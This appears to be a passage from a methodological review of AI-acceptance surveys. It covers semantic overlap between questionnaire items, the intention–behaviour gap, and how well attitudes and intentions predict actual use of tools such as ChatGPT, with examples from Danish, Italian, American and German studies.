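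Gefen and Larsen also proposed a way to control for wording. They fitted the model to the real answers with each item's loading fixed at the value they had calculated from the articles, and checked how much worse the fit became. If the loadings reflected only wording, this should have made little difference. With the newspaper values, the model's chi-squared, a measure of misfit, rose significantly, from 62.8 to 138.3. With the business press values, they report a similar rise of 67.2, but they print a chi-squared of 71.1, which would be a rise of only 8.3 and not significant. One of these figures must be wrong, so the newspaper comparison is the safer evidence.

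The control can show that people's answers reflect more than the wording of the questions. Despite its name, it doesn't produce a corrected correlation between usefulness and intention, which someone interested in adoption would want.

Journalists may write about ease and usefulness together because easy tools actually tend to be more useful, so a match with newspapers doesn't prove that the respondents were only reacting to words. Gefen and Larsen allow for this, and suggest that the link may be well known enough to show up in ordinary writing.

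### Predicting which answers go together

Gefen and Larsen's work is part of a wider research programme, the semantic theory of survey response, which holds that much of the correlation between survey items comes from overlap in their meaning. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true and will almost certainly rate "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same way. Most items are less closely related, but someone who likes working at a company will probably also agree that they don't want to quit.

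Arnulf and colleagues used latent semantic analysis and a second algorithm, based on a dictionary-like database, to score the similarity of every pair of items in four Norwegian surveys. They then checked how well these scores accounted for the correlations between real answers:

| Survey | Respondents | Explained by wording | Explained by wording and scale membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1,649 at a financial company | 79% | 86% |
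| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 255 at a research agency | 53% | 68% |
| Leadership, job satisfaction and work outcomes | 981 in the armed forces | 47% | 87% |
| Personality | 5,332 business students | 0.4% | Not reported |

The often-quoted 86% comes from a model that used both the similarity between two items and the scales they belonged to. Both are known before a survey starts, but how strongly two scales will correlate is not, so the model estimated that from the answers. It reproduced the average correlation between each pair of scales exactly, as a regression automatically does when it has a separate term for each pair. The 79% is a better estimate of what wording contributes.

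Even the 79% depended partly on human judgment. The algorithms could not distinguish "It is raining" from "It is not raining", so they could not predict which items would correlate negatively. In the leadership survey, Arnulf and colleagues added the minus signs themselves, on the theory that passive management is the opposite of good leadership. They were right about 255 of the 264 negative correlations. The model's weights were also estimated from the answers it had to explain, so the 79% measures fit to those answers rather than accuracy on a new survey.

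The personality test is an important exception. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this, because the designers of such tests try to cover a wide range of behaviour instead of asking the same thing in different words. For example, one item about sociability might ask about parties and another about talking to strangers, and researchers have to ask people to find out how the answers are linked. Weaknesses in the algorithms may also have contributed, and better algorithms might find more overlap between the items.

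None of these surveys was about AI, but acceptance questionnaires look more like the leadership survey than the personality test. "Using the system would improve my job performance" and "Using the system increases my productivity" are nearly the same statement. In AIAS-4, the statement that AI will improve one's life and the statement that AI will improve one's work overlap by design.

### Whether shared meaning is a bias

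Psychometricians can reply that items on the same scale are supposed to overlap. That is why averaging them reduces noise, and Cronbach's alpha rises with the overlap. Overlap becomes a problem when it extends to a second scale that researchers treat as a cause or an effect of the first. Researchers use factor analysis to check that the scales are distinct. But Arnulf and colleagues found that wording could predict correlations between scales too, and that the usual measures of fit were generally better in the surveys where wording explained more. Good fit is therefore weak evidence that two scales measure separate things.

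A later result makes it harder to classify shared meaning as common method variance. *Measuring the menu, not the food* (Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon, 2024) describes research in which managers, their superiors and their subordinates all rated the managers' leadership. Having several raters lets researchers separate the part of the scores that reflects the quality being rated from the part that reflects who did the rating. Similarity in meaning showed up mostly in the first part and hardly at all in the second. The paper concludes that the meaning of the items is the construct. This goes further than the evidence, since raters who agree on what "inspiring" means may also be observing the same inspiring manager. But the evidence does suggest that wording and answering habits are separate reasons for agreement, and that removing one would leave the other in place.

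The Monday and Tuesday example also shows the limits of the semantic argument. The two answers correlate almost perfectly because of what the words mean, so the correlation is not an empirical discovery, but the answers still tell you what day it is. Similarly, wording may explain why nurses who call an AI tool useful also say they intend to use it, but their scores still separate enthusiasts from sceptics. Arnulf and colleagues predicted which items would correlate, but not which respondents would agree with them.

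The semantic results do undermine inferences from one scale to another. If usefulness and intention correlate partly because the items overlap in meaning, the correlation is poor evidence that making a tool more useful would persuade more people to adopt it. Adding questions may not help much either. Arnulf and colleagues report that the first four or five answers to the 45-item leadership questionnaire were enough to predict the next 40 fairly precisely. They suggest that researchers calculate the correlations expected from the wording before collecting data, then study where people's answers depart from them.

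The critics' conclusion therefore holds for the link between usefulness and use, where the same belief looks several times as predictive when people also rate their own behaviour. It's less clear how far it holds for intention, which was closely related to logged use in the offices that Venkatesh and colleagues studied. Sharma and colleagues recommend asking people for a number, such as hours of use last week, because it is less prone to the bias than a rating and easier to collect than logs. People remember such numbers badly, but their errors are less likely to look like evidence for the model. If the hospital instead asks its nurses to agree or disagree that they use the AI tool regularly, their attitude scores will probably seem to predict use well, even if the nurses don't use it.

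## From attitude and intention to later use

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by surveying people first and measuring what they do later. Defenders of acceptance surveys say the surveys predict later behaviour well if the questions ask about that specific behaviour. A hospital that wants to know which nurses will use its AI tool next month should ask them about using that tool next month, not about AI in general. A good deal of evidence supports this, most of it from research on health and older office software.

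### Attitude, intention and expectation

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something, and an intention is a decision to do something. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) describe intentions as instructions that people give themselves. They distinguish goal intentions, such as spending less time on paperwork, from behavioural intentions, such as using the AI tool to write Monday's handover notes. A behavioural expectation is a person's own estimate of how likely they are to do something.

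People's attitudes, intentions and expectations about using a tool can differ. A nurse may admire the tool but not intend to use it, because she writes her notes faster by hand. She may intend to use it but expect that she won't, because the ward is short of staff. Or she may expect to use it without having decided to, because the hospital is about to build it into the patient records. An expectation can account for obstacles and pressures that an intention leaves out, so it may be the better forecast when people have little control over their work. Questionnaires often combine the two. Venkatesh and colleagues measured intention by asking employees whether they intended to use the system, planned to use it and predicted that they would, although the last question measures expectation.

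### The principle of compatibility

By the 1970s many psychologists doubted that attitudes predicted behaviour well. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, replied that researchers had often measured an attitude to one thing and behaviour towards another. They described both attitudes and behaviour by four elements: the action, its object, the setting and the time. After reviewing the research, they concluded that attitudes and behaviour are strongly related only when they match closely on at least the object and the action. This became known as the principle of compatibility.

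Suppose the hospital wants to predict whether nurses will use its new tool to write their reports next month. Here is how two survey statements compare with that behaviour:

| Element | Behaviour to predict | "AI is good for society" | "I will use this tool for my reports next month" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Using | None | Using |
| Object | The hospital's tool | AI in general | The hospital's tool |
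| Setting | Writing reports | Society | Writing reports |
| Time | Next month | None | Next month |

The first statement doesn't match the behavior in any respect. A nurse could agree with it because she has read about new medicines, and still dislike the tool on her ward. The second matches the behavior fully, but it also differs from the first by stating an intention rather than an attitude. To isolate the effect of compatibility, researchers have to compare attitudes with other attitudes.

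Davidson and Jaccard did this in a 1979 study of the contraceptive pill, which Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior* uses to illustrate the point. They asked women about four attitudes, from general to specific, and found out two years later whether the women had used the Pill. The last column gives a rough equivalent for the hospital:

| Attitude towards | Correlation with use | R² | Equivalent for AI |
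|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 | 1% | AI |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 | 10% | This AI tool |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 | 28% | Using this AI tool |
| Using them in the next two years | 0.57 | 33% | Using it in the next month |

A woman who approved of birth control might have preferred another method or wanted a child. Naming the object and the action produced most of the improvement, and naming the period added little. The same women gave all four answers, so differences between groups of people can't explain the pattern.

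Ajzen and Fishbein's theory can account for some of the evidence that critics cite against it. If scores on general scales such as GAAIS and ATTARI-12 barely predict who uses a particular tool, that is what Ajzen and Fishbein would expect. It would still be a problem for a company that buys a general scale to decide who should get a licence.

General attitudes should be better at predicting general patterns of behaviour. Suppose that a favourable attitude to AI correlates at only 0.2 with each of twenty acts, such as using a chatbot, trying a translation app or opening the tool on the ward. Suppose also that any two of these acts correlate at 0.2, and that all of them are about equally common. The correlation between the attitude and the number of acts a person performs is then

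(20 × 0.2) / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.2) ≈ 0.41

The total is easier to predict than a single act because chance events, such as a broken login, partly cancel out. A general scale could therefore predict fairly well who will take up AI in many parts of life, even if it is nearly useless to the hospital.

Nobody can ask a compatible question about a tool that doesn't exist yet, and answers about next month are little help in predicting use next year, when the tool may have changed. Answers to closely matched questions also explain less about why people act as they do. If a nurse says she will use the tool for her reports and then does, the hospital has a good forecast but doesn't know what would have changed her mind.

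### How well intentions predict behaviour

The most cited estimate of how well intention predicts behaviour comes from Paschal Sheeran, who combined ten earlier meta-analyses in 2002. Sheeran and Webb report that these covered 422 studies that measured intention first and behaviour later, with an average correlation of 0.53. Squaring that correlation gives the commonly quoted figure that intention explains 28% of the variance in behaviour.

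A correlation of 0.53 means that intention accounts for about 28% of the variation in behaviour, not that 28% of people do what they intend. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a correlation of that size would correctly place about 68% of people in the heavier-using or lighter-using half. Most questionnaires predict much less accurately. Sheeran and Webb report that intention predicts behaviour better than attitudes, social norms, confidence in one's ability, perceived risk or personality.

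Other reviews give similar figures. The US National Cancer Institute estimates that intentions explain 20 to 30% of the variance in health behaviours. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) reviewed 185 studies of that theory, a successor to the theory of reasoned action that adds perceived behavioural control, a person's belief about how far the behaviour is up to them. The theory explained 39% of the variance in intention and 27% in behaviour. It explained more of the variance in behaviour when people reported their own behaviour (31%) than when researchers observed or recorded it (21%). This drop is much smaller than the one in the studies of perceived usefulness, where R² fell from 35% with agree–disagree items to 3% with logs.

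Defenders can also argue that these figures are too low, because behaviour over a short period depends partly on chance. A nurse may use the tool less in March because she was ill or had easy patients. Suppose that, for reasons like these, use in one month correlates at only 0.6 with use in another. Then even a perfect measure of each nurse's long-run tendency to use the tool would correlate at only √0.6, or about 0.77, with her use in a single month. An intention that correlates at 0.53 with that month's use would correlate at about 0.68 with the long-run tendency. This correction makes the theory look better, but for a hospital that needs to predict use in March, the correlation is still 0.53.

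A correlation doesn't establish that intentions cause behaviour. People who already exercise usually intend to keep exercising, for instance, but habit may cause both the intention and the exercise. Webb and Sheeran looked for stronger evidence in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006). They collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to either a treatment that strengthened their intentions or a control group, then compared the two groups' behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36.

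The correlation would have predicted this result very well, although Sheeran and Webb cite the result as a warning that a correlation doesn't indicate how much behaviour will change when intentions do. If intention causes behaviour, and a person one standard deviation higher in intention is 0.53 standard deviations higher in behaviour, then raising intention by 0.66 should raise behaviour by 0.66 × 0.53, or 0.35. The close match may be partly luck, since the experiments and the correlational studies covered different behaviours, and some treatments may have changed behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching skills. Even so, it is fairly good evidence that intentions have some of the effect on behaviour that the theory claims.

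### People who intend to act and don't

The difference between what people intend and what they do is known as the intention–behaviour gap. Prestwich (2015) and colleagues describe a way to locate it, which is to sort people into four groups:

| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to act | Inclined actors | Inclined abstainers |
| Did not intend to act | Disinclined actors | Disinclined abstainers |

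People who intend to do something but don't (inclined abstainers) weaken the correlation between intention and behavior, as do people who act without having intended to (disinclined actors). In health research, most of the gap between intention and behavior comes from inclined abstainers.

This matters for forecasts because the two kinds of error don't cancel out. Suppose 80 of 100 nurses intend to use the tool and 40 of them do, while two of the other 20 also use it. A hospital that counted intentions would expect 80 users and get 42. A "no" would be much more reliable than a "yes", since it would be right for 18 of 20 nurses and a "yes" for half.

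AI may not follow the pattern of exercise and medical screening. People seldom attend a screening appointment without meaning to, but they can easily start using AI because their employer has switched it on or their search engine now answers with it. Disinclined actors (people who do something without having intended to) could therefore be much more common with AI, and counting intentions could underestimate how many people will use it.

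Sheeran and Webb also review what makes people follow through on their intentions. The stability of an intention is the best predictor, better than how certain people say they are. Researchers measure stability by asking the same people twice and comparing their answers. People also act more often on intentions based on their own beliefs and feelings about an action than on those based on social pressure. On this evidence, a nurse who plans to use the tool because she likes it is more likely to follow through than one who plans to use it because her manager is keen on it.

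People are more likely to take easier actions, but their *beliefs* about how difficult an action is, or how much control they have over it, don't consistently affect whether they carry out their intentions. Sheeran and Webb suggest that people may generally overestimate the difficulty. This is a problem for acceptance questionnaires, which measure how easy people think a system is, not how easy it is. The hospital would probably learn more by watching five nurses try to log in than by giving them such a questionnaire.

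Some failures have little to do with motivation. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot what they intended to do after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had something else to attend to. Nurses are often interrupted, so many could fail to open a tool they meant to use.

Experience can at first make people's intentions more stable, and so more predictive, but with more practice people start to act out of habit and their intentions matter less. Intentions should therefore predict use best among people who know the tool but haven't yet made it part of their routine. A survey that the hospital runs before anyone has seen the tool would probably predict less well, and so might a survey of people who have used it every day for two years.

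### Months later in the office

Research on technology acceptance has produced fewer tests of this kind. Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister (2007), in *Technology acceptance*, combined 569 findings from 95 studies of TAM. Most of the research had modelled intention and its effect on self-reported use, and they questioned that emphasis.

In *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996), Bernadette Szajna asked people how useful and easy they found an email system and whether they intended to use it, then measured their use 15 weeks later. The results supported TAM as a way to predict intentions, and researchers who cite the study in support of TAM should specify this. The results also suggested that self-reported use may be a poor substitute for actual use, and that the model should account for experience.

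The study by Venkatesh and colleagues better supports the defenders because it measured use with logs. Its questions also closely matched the behaviour, since they specified the system, the act of using it and the number of months.

In 2010 Turner and colleagues reviewed the evidence more broadly in *Does the technology acceptance model predict actual use?*, which covered 79 studies relating TAM's constructs to reported or recorded use. For each study, they calculated the share of tests that found a statistically significant relationship, then averaged these shares. On average, perceived usefulness was significantly related to reported use in 78% of a study's tests, but to recorded use in only 53%. Intention predicted use more dependably than perceived usefulness or ease of use did, as the theory implies, since intention is the closest of the three to the behaviour.

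The difference between 78% and 53% is weaker evidence than it seems that relying on reported use makes the model look more accurate than it is. Only nine studies tested usefulness against recorded use, and the confidence interval was very wide. If each of the nine had produced a single yes or no, a rate of 53% would have a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 80%, which includes the rate for reported use.

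Turner's method, known as vote counting, also has a problem. Whether a result is significant depends on the sample size as well as the strength of the relationship. Suppose the true correlation between usefulness and use is 0.3 in every workplace, however researchers measure use. About 53% of studies with 46 people would find a significant correlation, compared with about 78% of studies with 81 people. So both of Turner's percentages could come from the same relationship if the studies that used logs were smaller.

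Vote counting can also make a weak relationship look strong. With 1,000 people in each study, about 89% of studies would detect a correlation of 0.1 between usefulness and use, even though usefulness would explain only 1% of the variance in use. A manager who read that nearly nine in ten studies found a significant relationship could easily think that the questionnaire predicted use very well. The average correlations that Sharma and colleagues collected are therefore more informative than vote counts.

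Turner and colleagues were partly responding to a failure that one of them had seen. Keung, Jeffery and Kitchenham (2004), in *The Challenge of Introducing a New Software Cost Estimation Technology*, studied a small software company considering a new tool for estimating project costs. The TAM results were favourable, but a year later nobody at the company was using the tool.

One case can't show how often such forecasts fail, since a model that is right about most companies will still be wrong about some. The case is also less damning than "nobody" makes it sound. People in a small company depend on the same managers and projects, so if the company drops a tool, all of its users stop using it at once. Ten non-users in one office are therefore closer to one failed forecast than to ten. But the case shows a risk in adding up individual answers. Each employee can honestly report that a tool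 looks useful, but whether the company keeps it may depend on something no questionnaire covered.

### ChatGPT and small firms

Research on AI uses the terms intention and behaviour, but the studies often lack a design that justifies them. Hester (2026), in *Behavioral Intention and Actual Use of ChatGPT in Higher Education*, analysed an existing survey of 751 people at colleges and universities. Three items measured their intention to use ChatGPT, and one asked how often they used it, on a scale from 0 (never) to 7 (several times a day). The correlation was 0.49, so intention explained 24% of the variance in reported use.

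Despite the title, the "actual use" was self-reported, in the same questionnaire as people's intentions, so the shared method may have raised the correlation. People described how often they already used ChatGPT and what they meant to do in future, so Hester's regression in effect uses plans for the future to predict present habits, which is the wrong order. Two of the three intention items ask about *continuing* to use ChatGPT, one of them about continuing to use it frequently. Someone who has never used it can hardly agree with either, so part of the correlation follows from the wording.

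The study draws conclusions about students, but its sample also included faculty and staff. Hester acknowledges the problems with self-reports and with a single survey, and recommends that future studies follow people over time and use digital records. The 0.49 is close to Sheeran's 0.53 but doesn't confirm it, because Sheeran's studies measured intention before behavior.

Even if the 24% is right, knowing people's intentions doesn't make predictions for individuals much more accurate. Predicting the average for everybody would typically be off by 2.1 points on the 0–7 scale, and taking each person's intention into account reduces the typical error to 1.8.

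Dosanjh (2026), in *The AI Implementation Paradox in Danish SMEs*, followed the question further, into what happened after people had decided to use AI. The study is based on interviews with owners and staff at six small Danish firms that had tried AI for marketing and related work:

| Firm | Staff | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 6 | Gave up after three to four months |
| Social services provider | 14 | Paused its use |
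| Restaurant | 8 | Tried five tools and gave up after two months |
| Consultant | 1 | Still used ChatGPT after more than a year |
| Digital agency | 10 | Built several tools into its work |
| Online shop | 3 | Used ChatGPT for two tasks but never expanded |

The interviews give believable reasons why people abandon a tool they meant to use. The owner of the first restaurant had expected to save time, but one Instagram post took about an hour longer with AI than without. At the social services provider, getting text that suited its values took three to four times as long as planned. The consultant had set aside two hours every Friday morning to learn, and after about six weeks was saving 30 to 40% of the time spent on documents. Busy owners may not have time to learn a tool that would later save them time, and a question about intention is unlikely to detect this.

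The online shop's owner also wanted to use AI for newsletters and videos, "but somehow it just doesn't happen." A survey that asked only whether the firm used AI would count this as a success, even though the owner had not carried out these plans. Compatibility therefore matters for the outcome measure as much as for the question, because an intention to use AI for newsletters can only be tested by checking whether the owner uses it for them.

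Dosanjh chose the firms because their outcomes differed, so the three failures out of six can't be used to estimate a failure rate for Danish firms in general. Interviewees also described their original intentions after they knew the outcome. Some details are inconsistent. The interviews reportedly took place between March and October 2024, but one director describes a pause after the first quarter of 2025.

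The ratings are a bigger problem for the main conclusion that the successful firms didn't differ from the failed ones in initial enthusiasm. Dosanjh reports that the six firms rated the importance of AI between 7 and 10 out of 10, but elsewhere gives the three failed firms ratings of 6 to 7. If the second range is right, every rating above 7 came from a firm that kept using AI, as an acceptance model would predict. Importance isn't quite the same as intention, and six remembered ratings are far too few to support the model, but they don't support the claim that enthusiasm made no difference either.

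Neither study compares what people said they would do with a later record of what they did. Voncken, Cheng and colleagues, and Sehgal and colleagues examined donated chat histories, which record behaviour, but they compared them with what people remembered or admitted, not with earlier plans. A hospital could test whether plans predict use of its own tool. It would ask nurses how often they intend to use the tool for their reports next month, and separately how often they expect to, then compare the answers with that month's usage logs, with each nurse's consent. A hundred nurses would be enough for a rough answer. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.63, enough to show that the answers have some predictive value but not whether the forecast is mediocre or good.

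## What the constructs leave unexplained

Even well-matched questions about nurses' plans would probably explain less than half of the variance in their use of the hospital's tool. Researchers often call the unexplained part a "residual effect", but they use the phrase for three different quantities, and the hospital would have to deal with each differently.

### Three meanings of residual

Suppose the hospital describes each nurse's weekly use of the tool with the equation

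use = a + b × attitude + g × group + e

Attitude stands for whatever constructs the questionnaire measures. Group is 1 for members of some group, such as night staff, and 0 for everyone else. Software estimates a, b and g from the data, and e is the part of a nurse's use that the rest of the equation does not explain.

| Quantity | Place in the equation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | The spread of e | Two day nurses with the same attitude score use the tool twice and 20 times a week |
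| Group gap | g | Night nurses use it five times a week less than day nurses with the same scores |
| Common shift | A change in a | The hospital builds the tool into patient records, and everyone uses it ten more times a week |

A difference between groups can be important but barely affect R². If half of all people have used AI, and the rate differs by 12 percentage points between equal numbers of men and women, gender explains only 1.4% of the variance in who has used it.

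R² doesn't change when everyone's use shifts by the same amount. If every nurse uses the software ten more times this month than last, attitude correlates with use exactly as before, but last month's equation predicts ten too few uses for each nurse. A survey at a single time gives only one value of the intercept, a, so researchers can't tell from it how much of that value depends on the current software and rules.

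The same cause can appear in any of the three places. If one hospital's managers encourage staff to use AI, this raises *a* for all its nurses. In a survey of many hospitals, encouragement produces a group gap if the researchers recorded which hospitals encourage AI use. Otherwise, it becomes part of *e*.

### Noise that looks like a missing cause

Some of the unexplained variance comes from poor measurement. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that isn't random noise, and noise lowers correlations according to the formula

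observed r = true r × √(reliability of attitude × reliability of use)

If the true correlation between attitude and use is 0.5, and the measures have reliabilities of 0.8 for attitude and 0.5 for use, the observed correlation is about 0.32. Explained variance falls from 25% to 10%. Measurement error therefore accounts for 15 of the 90 percentage points left unexplained, and perfect measures would still leave 75% unexplained. ATTARI-12 had a reliability of about 0.8 over a month, and 0.5 is plausible for a single question about use.

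Noise in a measure can also leave part of a group gap unexplained. Suppose women use AI less than men only because their attitudes are less favourable. Controlling for a perfect measure of attitude would remove the whole gap, but controlling for one with a reliability of 0.8 within each sex would leave a fifth of it. A 12-point gap would shrink to 2.4 points, and it would be a mistake to call the remainder a direct effect of sex.

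### Causes that attitude scales leave out

Much of the remainder comes from people's circumstances. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, report a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. It covered 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, such as teaching, accounting and software development. After adjusting for occupation, age, gender and experience, they estimated how many workers had used a chatbot for work:

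| What the employer does | Have used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provides a company chatbot | 57% |
| Provides training | 69% |
| Encourages use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use rose from 7% with no initiative to 28% with all three.

Employers didn't adopt these policies at random, and the comparison doesn't control for attitudes, so firms whose staff were keen on AI may have been quicker to encourage its use. But a firm's size, age, productivity and other recorded traits explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Keen workers might also be more likely to notice encouragement. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this by replacing each worker's description of the employer's policy with coworkers' descriptions, and the results held.

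UTAUT covers some of this through its questions on social influence and facilitating conditions, but attitude scales such as ATTARI-12 don't. Even UTAUT's questions can't be used to measure the effect of a rule that applies to everyone in the survey, because there is nobody without the rule to compare them with.

People with similar beliefs about AI can also have different intentions depending on whether they have used it before. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reports an earlier survey that asked 18,000 workers in which tasks ChatGPT could halve working time. Workers who had used ChatGPT chose 32.6% of their tasks, and those who had not used it chose 30.6%. But the users intended to use it within two weeks for 36.3% of the tasks they chose, and the non-users for only 3.3%. Habit may explain part of this difference,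 though past use also reflects any obstacles that had kept people from using the tool.

When workers expected large time savings on a task but didn't intend to use ChatGPT for it, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% mentioned fear of being replaced or becoming dependent on it, although fears are a large part of many attitude scales. Employer restrictions accounted for 61% of such cases among financial advisers, who handle sensitive data, and 5% among teachers.

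How often a nurse uses the tool may also depend on how often her colleagues use it. Suppose each extra use by the average nurse on a ward leads every nurse there to add half a use. A campaign that would add one use per nurse if they ignored one another would then add two, because each nurse also responds to the others' increase. Comparing nurses on the same ward would show only the use that the campaign adds directly, since their colleagues influence them all equally.

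Price probably explains little of the difference in AI use between rich countries. Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed workers in the US and six European countries for *Mind the Gap* (2026), and they note that ChatGPT costs about the same in all of them and has a free version. They also say that people may not count AI built into other products, such as the summaries above search results, as AI use. Someone who dislikes AI may read these summaries every day, so an attitude score is unlikely to predict this kind of use well.

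### Italy and the United States

Comparisons between countries show how much the unexplained variation depends on what researchers control for. *Embracing gen AI* (Loschiavo, Armantier and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compared surveys of about 1,300 Americans and 1,900 Italians. In the US, 36.4% had used generative AI in the past year, compared with 31.0% in Italy.

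A Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition estimates how much of this 5.4-point gap came from the make-up of the two populations. In effect, it calculates how many Italians would use AI if Italy had America's mix of ages, education, sexes and work statuses, but each demographic group in Italy kept its current rate of use. Only 16% of Italians have a degree, compared with 33% of Americans, and a smaller share are under 40. With America's mix, about 41% of Italians would use AI, which is above the American figure. Demographics therefore account for 10.1 points, and the unexplained part is −4.7 points.

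So the controls eliminate the gap, but it is less certain that they reverse it. The Italian survey took place about six months after the American one, while use was growing quickly. In Denmark, the share of workers in the 11 occupations who had used ChatGPT for work rose by about nine points between late 2023 and late 2024. A common shift half that size would account for the whole −4.7.

The result also depends on which country's rates of AI use the calculation applies. Young Italians were much more likely than young Americans to have used AI (63% against 47%), so a younger population makes more difference at Italian rates. Adding the separate effects of age and education, ignoring their overlap, gives about 11 points at Italian rates but only six at American rates, enough to explain the gap but not to reverse it.

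The decomposition didn't include attitudes, so the −4.7 doesn't measure what attitudes leave unexplained. Loschiavo and colleagues compared attitudes separately. Among people with similar demographics and awareness of AI, Italians were 17 points more likely than Americans to expect AI to improve their well-being and 14 points more likely to expect it to improve their finances. Yet they were no more likely to plan to use it for work, education or leisure, and less likely to plan to use it for financial advice. Italians and Americans may use the answer scale differently, but if their answers are comparable, Italians' greater optimism didn't come with stronger intentions.

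Bick and colleagues examined a larger gap, in AI use at work. Adoption averaged 10.9 points lower in the six European countries than in the US. Demographics, occupation, industry and firm size explained 55% of the gap. When they added employer encouragement to the model, it explained nearly all of the gap. Encouragement may partly result from adoption, since a firm whose staff already use AI has more reason to approve of it. But a researcher who had left out encouragement might easily have attributed the remaining gap to European culture.

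### The gender gap

An analysis of 18 studies with more than 140,000 people found that women were about 20% less likely than men to use generative AI, according to Jackson (2025), in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*. The Danish survey of 18,000 workers shows how far controls reduce such a gap:

| Women compared with men who have | Gap in ever using ChatGPT for work |
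|---|---|
| The same occupation | 15.9 points |
| Also similar age, experience, earnings and wealth | 13.8 points |
| Also the same workplace and similar tasks | 11.8 points |

Beliefs about usefulness can't explain the remaining gap, because women were about as optimistic as men. Women thought ChatGPT could halve their time on 32.7% of their tasks, compared with 31.7% for men. A construct can predict use well among both women and men, but it explains a gap between them only to the extent that their averages on it differ. Women were less certain of their estimates, and controlling for this reduced the gap from 11.8 to 10.4 points.

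A German study of more than 4,800 people of working age did control for attitudes. Katharina Diener, one of its researchers, told IAB-Forum that the gap between men and women fell from 16 points to about eight after controls for age, education, income, job context, attitudes and skills. The remaining eight points may include a direct effect of sex, but they may also reflect noise in the measures of attitude and skill, and causes the study didn't control for. The gap also depends on which use researchers ask about. Bick and colleagues found an average gap of only four points in use at work across their seven countries, and men were ahead in all of them except Germany.

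Employers may be able to narrow the gap between men and women in chatbot use. In the late-2024 Danish survey, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found a gap of 12 percentage points where employers didn't encourage chatbots and five where they did. Some of that difference arises because adoption was 83% with encouragement and 47% without it, and higher adoption leaves less room for a gap. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, men's odds of having used a chatbot were about 1.6 times women's without encouragement and still 1.4 times with it.

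Humlum and Vestergaard note that encouragement alone may widen the gap between men and women in frequent use. The Persistent reports a similar pattern in Pew's American figures. The gap in adoption is narrowing, but 27% of men use chatbots daily, compared with 20% of women.

### Changing beliefs without changing use

All these studies compare people as they are, but Humlum and Vestergaard also ran an experiment to test what happens when beliefs change. They randomly chose about half of 12,000 workers and showed them expert ratings of whether ChatGPT could halve the time needed for six typical tasks in their occupation. The others saw a summary of their own ratings. About 4,000 workers answered a second survey two weeks later.

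The information closed about 15% of the gap between workers' beliefs and the experts' ratings, and more than half of this effect remained after two weeks. But the information had no statistically significant effect on intentions to use ChatGPT, and workers who saw it didn't report using ChatGPT more. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that training needs, employer restrictions or other obstacles were holding people back.

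This is good evidence that telling people about time savings isn't enough to get them to use a tool, but much weaker evidence that beliefs have no effect on use. Before the experiment, workers with more optimistic beliefs had only slightly stronger intentions. Based on that relationship, the information should make a worker who had underestimated ChatGPT on all six tasks intend to use it for about 2.7 percentage points more of them. The experiment's estimate was 1.4 points, give or take 2.5, which is consistent with both 2.7 and no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that the result for intentions is within the range the earlier relationship predicts. To test whether beliefs matter, an experiment would have to change them more or include many more people.

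### Adding more constructs

Researchers usually respond to a low R² by adding constructs. A different paper called *Mind the Gap*, from a 2026 conference, applied UTAUT to generative AI at work in a survey of 200 people and a one-week diary study of 76. It found that AI literacy and job demands also helped explain use. Both may well be real causes, but R² in the original sample never falls when researchers add a predictor, even a column of random numbers.

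Suppose attitude truly explains 25% of the variance in use, and a researcher adds 20 constructs that have nothing to do with it. If all the predictors follow a bell curve, the average results are:

| Sample | Predictors | R² in that sample | R² for new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | Attitude | 26% | 23% |
| 100 people | Attitude and 20 irrelevant constructs | 41% | 4% |
| 1,000 people | Attitude | 25% | 25% |
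| 1,000 people | Attitude and 20 irrelevant constructs | 27% | 23% |

With 100 people, adding the extra constructs raises R² considerably but makes the model's predictions for new people much worse. Adjusted R², which accounts for the number of predictors, would average 25% in every row, so only testing the model on new people reveals the problem.

A large sample solves this only if the people being predicted resemble the people surveyed. A model based on Danish workplaces that don't encourage AI use would predict about 47% adoption among similar workers in workplaces that do, where the true figure is 83%. It would also overestimate the gender gap there. More questions about each worker's personality or beliefs wouldn't correct either error. A question about encouragement would help, but only if the original sample included both kinds of workplace.

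### Ranking with a weak predictor

A survey with a modest R² can still be useful, because many decisions only require knowing where use is likely to be higher. In the Danish data, expecting large time savings on a task correlated at only 0.19 with having used ChatGPT for it, which is an R² of about 4%. Yet men had used it for 23% of the tasks where they expected large savings and 8% of the others. For women, the figures were 13% and 4%. An employer could use this roughly threefold difference to choose which tasks to cover first in a training course, although some workers may expect savings on a task because they have already tried ChatGPT on it.

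Averaging makes the ranking of groups more accurate. Suppose attitude and AI use correlate at 0.3 among individual nurses, and differences between departments account for 10% of the variance in attitude. If everything else that affects use varies independently from nurse to nurse, average attitude and average use will correlate at about 0.53 across departments of 30 nurses and 0.72 across departments of 100.

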